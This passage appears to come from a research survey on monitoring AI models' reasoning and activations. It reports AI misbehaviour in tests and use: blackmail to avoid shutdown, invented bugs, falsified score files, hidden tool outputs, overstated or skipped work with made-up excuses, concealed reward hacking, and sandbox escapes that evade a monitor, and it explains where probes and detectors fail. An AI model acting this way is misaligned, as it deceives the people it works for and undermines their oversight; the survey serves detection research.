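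The second test gives weaker support. Removing the directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's score. The trained model's advantage shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of it remained. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest came from reportable concepts missing from their word list, or from changes the lens does not capture. Some of the improvement may have become automatic, but an incomplete list could produce the same result.

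The method might help with unsafe defaults in code. Developers could interrupt a coding model as it writes a login page, ask what an attacker could do with the code, and train it only on a good answer. If the training worked as it did for honesty, thoughts about attackers and exposed keys would come up while the model was writing, even without an interruption.

However, neither test involved a heavily practised behaviour. The model had to decide how to describe a fabricated bug or whether to follow a deceptive instruction, and both decisions allow deliberation. A strong coding habit might persist even when the right concept appears in the J-space, just as Sonnet 4.5 usually argued for the option it had rejected even though "BUT" appeared in its readings. A monitor that treated security words as proof that the model was being careful would then approve the unsafe code, so developers would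 still need to test the code itself.

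## Observations of frontier models in use and before release

Researchers choose the flaws in model organisms in advance. To learn which flaws arise in frontier models without being implanted, they rely on tests before release, audits and users' experience. These sources show that models can do more and more reasoning without writing it down, and that some of their misbehaviour looks habitual. Few of these observations include interventions that could show whether a behaviour is automatic.

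### How much models can do without writing

Researchers often express no-CoT capability as a time horizon. A model has a horizon of 20 minutes if, without writing any reasoning, it can solve half of the problems that take a person 20 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports results on 37 sets of tasks for Astra, which OpenAI released that September. The researchers told Astra to give its final answer as the first token of its reply. They estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, they had forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

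The new estimate is rough because Astra had nearly outgrown the tests, scoring at least 98% on ten of them. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to 18.7. When they instead left out the tests Astra had mastered, they got 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low. With the imaginary tasks included, the fitted curve is approximately

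$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/18.7)^{0.55}}$$

where $t$ is the time in minutes that a person would need and $p$ is the share of problems Astra solves, after a correction for guessing. The curve falls slowly. To reach 80%, the problems have to be ones that take a person only about a minute and a half, so Astra's silent reasoning is dependable over a much shorter range than its horizon suggests.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
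|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra also did better when the researchers added meaningless text to the question. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 raised its score on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points. Each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute, so a model can use text to do reasoning that the text does not describe.

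OpenAI's November study found that base models that predict text better can do more without a chain of thought. Developers measure prediction by perplexity, which is $e^L$ for an average loss of $L$ per token, so lower is better. A likely reason for the link is that a base model has to make each prediction in one forward pass, so better prediction favours computation inside the network.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT capability of the finished models. If the relationship holds, developers cannot easily avoid the problem, because they lower perplexity to make models more capable in general. draganover asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

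OpenAI's November study also found that training on data generated by models, like reinforcement learning, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI measures this controllability by testing whether a model can follow instructions about its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell with additional post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. The November result shows that developers cannot count on further training to keep controllability low.

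Developers may fail to notice when a model has a lot of control over its chain of thought. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test for it did not yet exist.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI warned in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) that AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor as the technology developed. Its staff have since tracked the properties that auditing and monitoring rely on while testing frontier models before release. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The evidence includes the tests of silent mathematics and of leaving out specified content, and an experiment on whether models could act without a monitor noticing.

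In that experiment, AISI had models try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can access and do. The monitor checked the models' actions but did not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out there. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of attempts, and an unidentified newer model, codenamed DERWENT, did so in 32%.

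These percentages exclude runs where the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

The last result fits the idea that short acts are the hardest to catch, since a few ordinary-looking commands give a monitor little evidence. But the models had been told to escape, and the monitor could not see any deliberation. The experiment therefore measured how well models can deliberately evade a monitor of actions, which is a different problem from harm that a monitor of deliberation would miss.

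AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, whatever causes the difference.

### The dispute over Astra

In September 2026, a public dispute began over whether Astra reasons less in visible text than earlier models. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI was using a new technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, argued that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible and that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line. Marcus cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

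OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in the system card, the safety document published with the model, according to the technology news site The Stack. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the trend was deeply worrying because chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published that week.

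The disagreement was mostly about the cause. Media reports said that Astra was a looped transformer, a network that sends its vectors through some of the same layers several times before producing a token, which lets it compute more steps between written tokens. OpenAI attributed the decline to Astra's greater capability, and said that neither its architecture nor any direct training pressure on the chain of thought was responsible. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

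Outsiders cannot settle this without details of the architecture. Pachocki has said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that counts every loop, looping is unlikely to explain a fivefold or greater rise in the time horizon. But OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, so the critics' concern is reasonable even if such changes do not explain Astra.

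The cause of the decline makes little difference to a monitor that reads only text, but it matters more for what developers could do. They could avoid a looped design, whereas a decline that comes with general capability would affect every developer that builds a more capable model.

### Why silent reasoning is not necessarily automatic

Models are getting better at doing tasks without a chain of thought, which weakens the argument that a sufficiently long harmful plan has to appear in the text. Suppose one step of a network intrusion would take a person 20 minutes to work out. GPT-5.5 would usually have needed to write out its reasoning to take that step, but Astra might manage without doing so about half the time. As the tasks that models can do without written reasoning get longer, they include more harmful acts.

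Readers disagreed about how dangerous Astra's estimated horizon was. One thought even four minutes of silent planning would be enough for a model to consider escaping and look for harmless-looking ways to investigate. Another replied that, provided AI companies were competent, 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough for ambitious long-term plans or for evading good monitors, but found the trend extremely concerning.

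A test of no-CoT capability shows that the model wrote no reasoning, but not whether its answer depended on reportable representations. Some of Astra's largest gains came on chains of lookups and causal reasoning, which require several steps in sequence. In Claude, answers to similar two-step questions depended heavily on the J-space. If Astra works similarly, much of its new ability is silent deliberation, which a monitor of internal representations might still read.

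### Internal readings from Anthropic's audits

Anthropic's audits of its own models are the best evidence of what happens inside a frontier model when it misbehaves. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes six test scenarios in which researchers used the Jacobian lens.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails about the affair, words such as "leverage" and "scandal" appeared in the lens readings. When it read about the shutdown, "threat" and "survival" appeared. Just before the model began writing its reply, the readings included "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

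"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, which suggests that the model represented the scenario as a possible test. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 such words and ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the scenario.

| Measure | Unmodified model | Words for testing removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which its reasoning called the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
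| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The suspicion therefore helped to restrain the model, and it depended on representations the model could report. The model still declined in 93% of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so the suspicion was not the only restraint. When the model did attempt blackmail, it treated the shutdown in its written reasoning as a real threat and blackmail as the only way out. This misbehaviour was deliberate, and a monitor could have found evidence of it in either the text or the J-space.

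Another scenario involved a prompt injection, which is text planted in an agent's input to manipulate it. When Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research on interpretability, an auditor returned false results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress. "Fake", "injection" and "fraud" had appeared in the readings while it processed the results, so it had apparently recognised the trick but did not tell the user. When the user asked about the results, "honest" and "disclosure" appeared.

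The other four scenarios came from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

| What the model did | Words in the lens readings |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a software bug, then inserted one and presented it as a discovery | "Panic" as it changed course, then "fake" before its text suggested any deception |
| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "Manipulation" as it typed the false values, and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit |
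| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value and did not say so | "Hiding" before the output came back, and "secret" just after |
| Had another agent approve its action, then treated this as a person's approval | "Fake" and "fraud" as it wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it acted |

In these cases at least part of the misbehaviour did not appear in the model's text, but the model represented it in terms it could have reported. A monitor that read only the text might have missed the decision to invent a bug when the model made it, while a monitor of the J-space could have flagged it.

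The researchers chose these examples, so they do not show how often the lens would miss such behaviour or raise a false alarm. Removing words showed a causal role only in the blackmail scenario. In the other five, the words may have been a reaction to the misbehaviour rather than a cause of it. All six scenarios also called for a response to unusual circumstances, where the workspace account predicts that a model will deliberate, so they are a poor test of whether a well-practised act would leave the same signs.

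### Misbehaviour that looks habitual

Users describe other faults that resemble habits more closely. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, draws mainly on experience with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When Opus 4.5 had to reproduce the experiments in a research paper and test some further ideas, it often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning this in its output.

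Greenblatt suspects that "subconscious" drives and heuristics, together with motivated reasoning, explain more of this than any deliberate plan to deceive. The likely source is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, where a model can earn more reward by skipping a difficult part than by trying it and visibly failing. If so, the models have practised the behaviour many times.

Several details fit this account. The models usually gave no reason for skipping a step. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of space for more text, as though the shrinking space were a cue to stop. The behaviour often persisted despite instructions to be thorough.

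Other details suggest that the models had at least some reportable knowledge of what they were doing. When Greenblatt asked whether a model had followed all its instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, models made up excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist, but when a human user only hinted at a gap, they conceded it. A fixed response to a cue would not obviously vary with who raised the gap, although training could have taught the models to respond differently to AI reviewers and human users.

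A model that admits an omission afterwards may not have represented it when it stopped. Similarly, coding agents can write a vulnerability without apparent thought and then recognise it on review. The invented bug in Opus 4.6 is a closer comparison, because that model also covered up a failure to complete its task. "Panic" and "fake" appeared in its readings during the cover-up, so at least one cover-up of this general kind was reportable at the time.

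Greenblatt's account gives no error rates and draws on unusually difficult tasks that models worked on alone for long periods. It is better evidence of a pattern worth testing than of the pattern's cause. Researchers could test the cause by removing a model's representations of incompleteness and concealment at the point where it stops early, then checking whether it still claims to have finished.

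A small training run at Google DeepMind helps separate the effect of practice from the effect of pressure on the text. According to the safety document for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, the training process in this run could see and therefore influence the model's thoughts. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

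In a comparable run without access to the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Practice alone did not remove them over that amount of training, which is modest evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. However, this result covers only the text, and the rise in unmentioned hacks could be due to concealment, silent reasoning or automatic computation.

### Underperformance on safety research

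Habits like these could be especially damaging in safety research, where results are often hard to check. Greenblatt thinks they probably already harm safety work modestly more than capabilities work, and expects the difference to grow as companies fix the problems that matter most commercially.

Researchers could test whether a model's performance depends on the stated purpose of its work by giving it matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and as capabilities research in the other. One hypothetical result is that the model does worse on the safety version without saying so, and its monitors don't flag it.

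Under the strong form of the hypothesis, one explanation is that the model could have learned to put less effort into tasks with certain features and, after enough practice, begun doing so without representing any decision to hold back.

The model could also have held back deliberately. If it objected to the work but avoided refusing, it might have thought this through silently or left the reason out of its text. An obstacle invented to suit the particular project would suggest deliberation, because inventing one seems to need more flexibility than giving a stock response.

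Signs of ethical doubt would not show that a model lowered its effort deliberately, because the same features of a task could cause both the doubts and an automatic drop in effort. Weak monitors can also miss misbehaviour that a model has written about, so the lack of a flag from the monitors would not show that the drop was automatic.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by replacing the model's representation of "safety" with that of "capabilities" while it works, or by removing the words for ethical doubt. If the performance gap closed, that would indicate that the behaviour depended on something the model could report. If the model then described the task differently but still did worse on it, an automatic response would be more likely. Matched tasks would suit this test because they measure harm without relying on what the model says.

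### What developers are asked to disclose

Concern about these trends has led to proposals for regular disclosure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers in 2025 to evaluate monitorability and report the results. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers file this information with the European Commission's AI Office. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, also recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies publish standard tests of whether a model's reasoning is clear, coherent and faithful.

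*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It selects five of 21 possible indicators based on how informative each would be and how easily developers could report it and outsiders could check it. The last column below gives a judgement of how much each of the five would help with automatic misbehaviour.

| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Use against automatic misbehaviour |
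|---|---|---|
| Access | The raw chain of thought and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | None directly, though outsiders could run their own tests |
| Naturalness | A score for how easily people can follow the reasoning | None |
| Faithfulness | Results from tests of whether the reasoning matches the computation | Could show that an influence is missing, but not why |
| Detection | The share of harmful acts that evade the monitor | Could show a high rate of misses, if the tests include such acts |
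| Uplift | How much the chain of thought adds to a monitor that sees actions | Could identify harms for which the text adds nothing |

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 and found that each of the five indicators appeared in at least one company's documents, but no company had reported all of them. Most results came from private tests that outsiders could not repeat. Disclosure also has limited effect on what companies do, since OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability and released the model anyway.

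Uplift is the most promising of the five for this purpose. If $R_{\text{both}}$ is the share of harmful acts that a monitor catches with the text and the actions, and $R_{\text{act}}$ is the share it catches with the actions alone, then

$$U = R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{act}}$$

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* includes an example in which Astra monitored another model for sabotage. With false alarms held to 1.5%, Astra detected 99% of sabotage when it could read the other model's chain of thought and 54% when it saw only actions.

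An average like this can hide a category of harm that the chain of thought does not help monitors detect. For example, the uplift would also be 45 points if the chain of thought added 50 points for 90% of harmful acts and nothing for the rest. Developers would need to report uplift separately for different kinds of harm, including flaws the model was not instructed to produce, such as insecure defaults in code. AISI already says that monitoring should detect mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

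Even then, an uplift of zero would not distinguish automatic computation from silent reasoning or concealment, because all five indicators concern the chain of thought and none requires testing the model's internal representations. Developers could add such an indicator by publishing how often a known misbehaviour persists after they remove the related reportable representations, along with a control showing that the removal worked. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating their audit with evaluators inside the companies, who could run this test themselves if they had access to the models' activations.

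## Detector trials: reading activations without relying on the model's report

Developers with access to a model's activations can search them for signs of harmful behaviour, including concepts the model could not report. They can train a small classifier on labelled examples, break activations into learned components, train another model to describe activations in words, or flag unusual activations. Any of these methods could in principle detect automatic computation, but most published trials have tested them on other problems, such as requests from malicious users or flaws implanted by researchers.

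### Probes

A probe converts an activation $h$ into a probability. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and rescales the total:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers run the model on examples labelled harmful or harmless, record its activations, and adjust the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probe's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. They then choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs very little extra computation.

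This procedure does not tie the weights to a word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, probes for properties such as verb tense still worked without their J-space component, so a probe can work without using the reportable part of an activation.

In the best-known early success, Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents in 2024. The researchers recorded activations for a generic question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction to measure. The probes predicted with an AUC above 0.99 when the models would misbehave, even though the researchers used no examples of the backdoor's trigger or of the bad behaviour to build them. The probes worked on models that insulted the user and on models that wrote vulnerable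 code.

These results do not show that the probes detected automatic behaviour. The probe direction was built from answers to a question about danger, so it may correspond to something the model could report, and nobody removed its J-space component to check. Researchers who later built probes for strategic deception suggested that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. In another study, simple probes did not generalise to models that had learned to mislead people during reinforcement learning from human feedback, without anyone intending it. This kind of deception is closer to a reinforced habit than a planted backdoor is.

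AI companies now build probes for their products, mainly to stop users from misusing the models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed probes Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. The probes in the paper are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them on short prompts and then tested them on other kinds of input. The table compares a basic probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the improved probe the researchers selected and a language model that reads the prompt.

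| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
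| Missed attacks disguised as part of a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in the long prompts because the harmless text around the request diluted its score. Dilution could also hide a harmful habit, since an exposed signing key may occupy one line of a coding session many thousands of tokens long. The selected probe limits dilution by averaging over windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest result, but it still missed more than two-fifths of the disguised attacks.

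*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, pairs linear probes with a small separate classifier to catch conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The pair can be harder to evade than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation.

Both systems look for dangerous requests or conversations. The AI company Reflection AI developed a probe that also covers the model's own actions, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The probe has about 350,000 parameters and was trained on the activations of Beam, the company's language model. It updates a running summary as the model processes each token, so its score depends on earlier messages as well as the current one.

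The researchers drew the probe's training data from over a million chunks of agents' work, each containing one request, action or explanation. Another language model labelled each chunk by answering a fixed set of questions about cyber policy. Training gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe currently scored highest in each chunk, so it could learn to react to the few tokens that mattered. When the researchers set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. A monitor based on the language model Kimi K3, which read only the text, caught 72.7%.

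### Whether a probe would recognise a habit

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what its designers had in mind. Suppose that deliberate sabotage produces two internal signals, one for an intention to conceal and one for the harmful act, and that the signal for concealment is clearer. Training might then give the sum inside the probe the form

$$w \cdot h + b = 4c + a - 2.5$$

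where $c$ and $a$ are 1 if the signal for concealment or for the act is present, and 0 otherwise. Deliberate sabotage gets a probability of 0.92 and harmless work gets 0.08. A habitual version of the same act, with no intention to conceal, gets 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would catch every deliberate case and miss every habitual one. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Developers could reduce the problem by labelling examples according to what the model did, regardless of what it seemed to be thinking. Alfano and colleagues partly do this, since their judge can mark an action as harmful because of its effect. In the login example, developers could run a security test on thousands of generated programs and label each one by whether it exposed a key. The probe would then learn from habitual cases as well as deliberate ones.

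This approach has two limitations. Someone has to know about a flaw before they can label it, so the probe is unlikely to find habits nobody has thought of. The probe might also learn to recognise the insecure code itself, in which case it would duplicate an ordinary code scanner. It would add more than a scanner if it fired before the model wrote the insecure line, which would also give developers a chance to intervene.

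### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for one property that researchers choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $f_i(h)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activating many features at once. The features resemble those in circuit tracing, but they describe the residual stream instead of replacing part of the network. A monitor can raise an alarm when certain features become active.

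The training does not name the features, so a person or another model usually examines the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label can work well on those inputs and fail when the data change. For example, a feature labelled "hard-coded password" might respond only to the style of password in the inputs the labeller examined.

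Sparse autoencoders are useful for studying automatic computation because their features do not have to be reportable. Gurnee and colleagues measured how many of Claude's features lie in the J-space. They passed each feature's direction through the Jacobian lens to get a score $s$ for every token in the vocabulary, then measured how sharply the scores peaked:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{average of } (s - \bar{s})^4}{\left(\text{average of } (s - \bar{s})^2\right)^2} - 3$$

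A bell curve gives $\kappa = 0$. A feature that points strongly towards a handful of words has a high $\kappa$, because a few scores lie far from the average. The researchers left out features that mainly push the model towards a particular next word. At the layer with the highest share, about 15% of all features counted as part of the J-space.

One of these features, for numerical limits and ranges, had a $\kappa$ of 20.9, and its top words included "limit" in several forms and languages. It responded to phrases such as "strictly positive" even when the model was not about to say "limit". Features with low values mostly tracked syntax and similar details, such as the loop variable in a countdown loop ($\kappa = 0.3$) and the first digit of a page range in an academic citation ($\kappa = 0.5$).

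The researchers found no large store of abstract plans or goals among the features outside the J-space, which is reassuring about complicated misbehaviour but less so about short harmful acts. A model that copies an insecure pattern may need only features for the name of a setting, an equals sign and a quoted string. Each is harmless and common, so an alarm tied to any one of them would go off constantly. The harm would lie in the combination, which a list of individually labelled features does not describe.

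The 15% figure also depends on imperfect tools. A feature can mix reportable and unreportable information, and a concept that takes several tokens to express may not produce a sharp peak.

An experiment with the chocolate-biased model from the earlier circuit study suggests how sparse autoencoders might help detect habits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to find out what was wrong with that model. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic data revealed features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes. It did not reveal the concept of reward-model bias that explained them, and it did not reliably improve the agent's success rate. But when a habit has no goal behind it, a feature for the specific behaviour could be what an auditor needs.

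### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary English, using two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a short description of the activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be poor.

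Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of text written by Claude, because without this step the verbaliser produced nonsense. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that allowed accurate reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned to use them. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

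Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. The J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in an activation, so descriptions this informative must reflect much that lies outside it.

The autoencoders helped explain some odd behaviour in Anthropic's models. In one audit, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the disagreement. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to that answer, though its response could look like a decision to hide the tool's output. References to deception appeared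 only as it wrote the number. Circuit tracing also showed that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's result. The error could therefore have come from a largely automatic preference for a stored answer, although the researchers did not test whether it depended on reportable representations.

In a training record from Claude Mythos Preview, the model had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, suggesting deliberate deception, although the model's output contained none of this reasoning.

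Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave an autoencoder to the agent auditing the chocolate-loving model. The agent could then find the concept underlying the model's biases without access to the training data, but it did not identify significantly more of the individual biases. This would be a drawback if a bias had no such underlying concept.

### Reading concepts the model could not name

A study posted on an online forum shortly after the J-space paper tested more directly whether an autoencoder can read what a model cannot report. It used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and an autoencoder Anthropic had released for that model. The researcher created vectors for concepts such as elephants, secrecy and loneliness, and used a Jacobian lens to split each vector into a reportable part and a remainder. The researcher then scaled both parts to the same size, added one or the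 other to the model's activations, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

With the split set at 2,000 lens directions, the model named the concept in 80% of trials when given the reportable part and in none when given the remainder. The autoencoder named it every time from either part. In a separate test on neutral text, the remainder still raised the log probability of the concept's word by at least 13.7 on average, equivalent to making the word several hundred thousand times more likely.

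Several controls make it unlikely that the autoencoder was guessing. It named no concept when the researcher injected nothing or injected random vectors. When the researcher added weak versions of the full vectors to activations from identical neutral text, the autoencoder named the concept 46% of the time, versus 0% without the injection. The researcher also joined the reportable part of one concept to the remainder of another, for six pairs of concepts. The model named a concept in three of 12 trials, always the one in the reportable part, while the autoencoder named both concepts in all 12.

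The main weakness is how the researcher drew the boundary between the reportable and unreportable parts. With 200 directions, an early test on six concepts gave the expected pattern, but a test on 16 gave the opposite. In the larger test, the model named the concept about half the time from the supposedly unreportable part and never from the reportable part. The researcher then tried a range of boundaries and chose the one with the cleanest result. The 2,000 directions also cover about a quarter of the model's 8,192 dimensions, whereas Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space by combinations of at most about 25 vectors. The experiment needs to be repeated with a boundary fixed in advance.

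Even a successful replication would only cover injected concepts, which have names and are much stronger than most natural signals. An automatic computation might use a quantity that is faint or has no obvious name. The study came closest to a natural computation in a preliminary test on counting the characters in a line. In that test, the autoencoder produced only vague or invented descriptions and never gave the exact count, which the Jacobian lens could recover.

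### Invented descriptions and other limits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that training did not reduce this rate. For example, a description of an activation from a passage about Korean history might name a historical source the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general topic were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's intentions this way, so an auditor looking for misconduct could mistake an invented motive for evidence.

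The verbaliser may also share the model's blind spots because it starts as a copy of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it, and they are unsure whether an autoencoder would find such information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims and improved results by using activations from several layers and positions. They also found that extended training could make the autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks, so better reconstruction does not guarantee a more useful description.

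Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, which limits how much of a model's work anyone can check this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a record longer than about 10,000 tokens. In one set of tests they sampled 50 tokens from each response. If a harmful act took up 20 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 would include any part of it only about 18% of the time. Deliberation often leaves traces over a longer stretch of text, so sampling is more likely to miss harmful acts that are automatic than ones the model planned.

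### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The methods described so far need labelled examples, named features or accurate descriptions. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs only a set of reference cases in which the model behaved acceptably. It flags an output if the activations behind it look unlike those in the reference cases, even if the output looks normal. For example, an agent might usually approve a payment because the invoice matches an order. If a hidden trigger causes it to approve another payment, its answer is the same, but its activations may differ.

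The simplest version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the reference average, taking account of how the reference activations vary:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the reference activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which measures how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. Suppose two internal signals each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An activation with both signals at 2 has a distance of about 2.1. If one is at 2 and the other at −2, the distance is about 8.9. The second distance is larger because that combination almost never occurs in the reference cases, even though neither signal is extreme on its own.

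This could help when features that are harmless alone become harmful together, and nobody has to name the combination. Results have been mixed. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested many such detectors on language models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. On some tasks, some detectors separated answers to prompts containing the name from other answers very well, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

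Habits pose a particular difficulty, because a habit that is common in the reference cases becomes part of what the detector treats as normal. Suppose that a harmful habit shifts one internal signal by $d$ standard deviations and occurs in a share $q$ of the reference cases. The habit moves the reference average towards itself by $qd$ and increases the variance from 1 to $1 + q(1-q)d^2$. The distance of a typical harmful case is then

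$$D = \frac{(1-q)\,d}{\sqrt{1 + q(1-q)\,d^2}}$$

For a shift of six standard deviations, the distance falls quickly as the habit becomes more common:

| Share of reference cases with the habit | Distance of a typical harmful case |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.9 |

At 5%, the harmful cases still stand out somewhat. At 20%, a detector could catch them only with a threshold low enough to flag many ordinary cases too. The method is therefore better suited to detecting a rare backdoor than an insecure default that the model uses every day. Developers would need to remove the habit from the reference cases, which they could do only after recognising it.

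### Rare harms and false alarms

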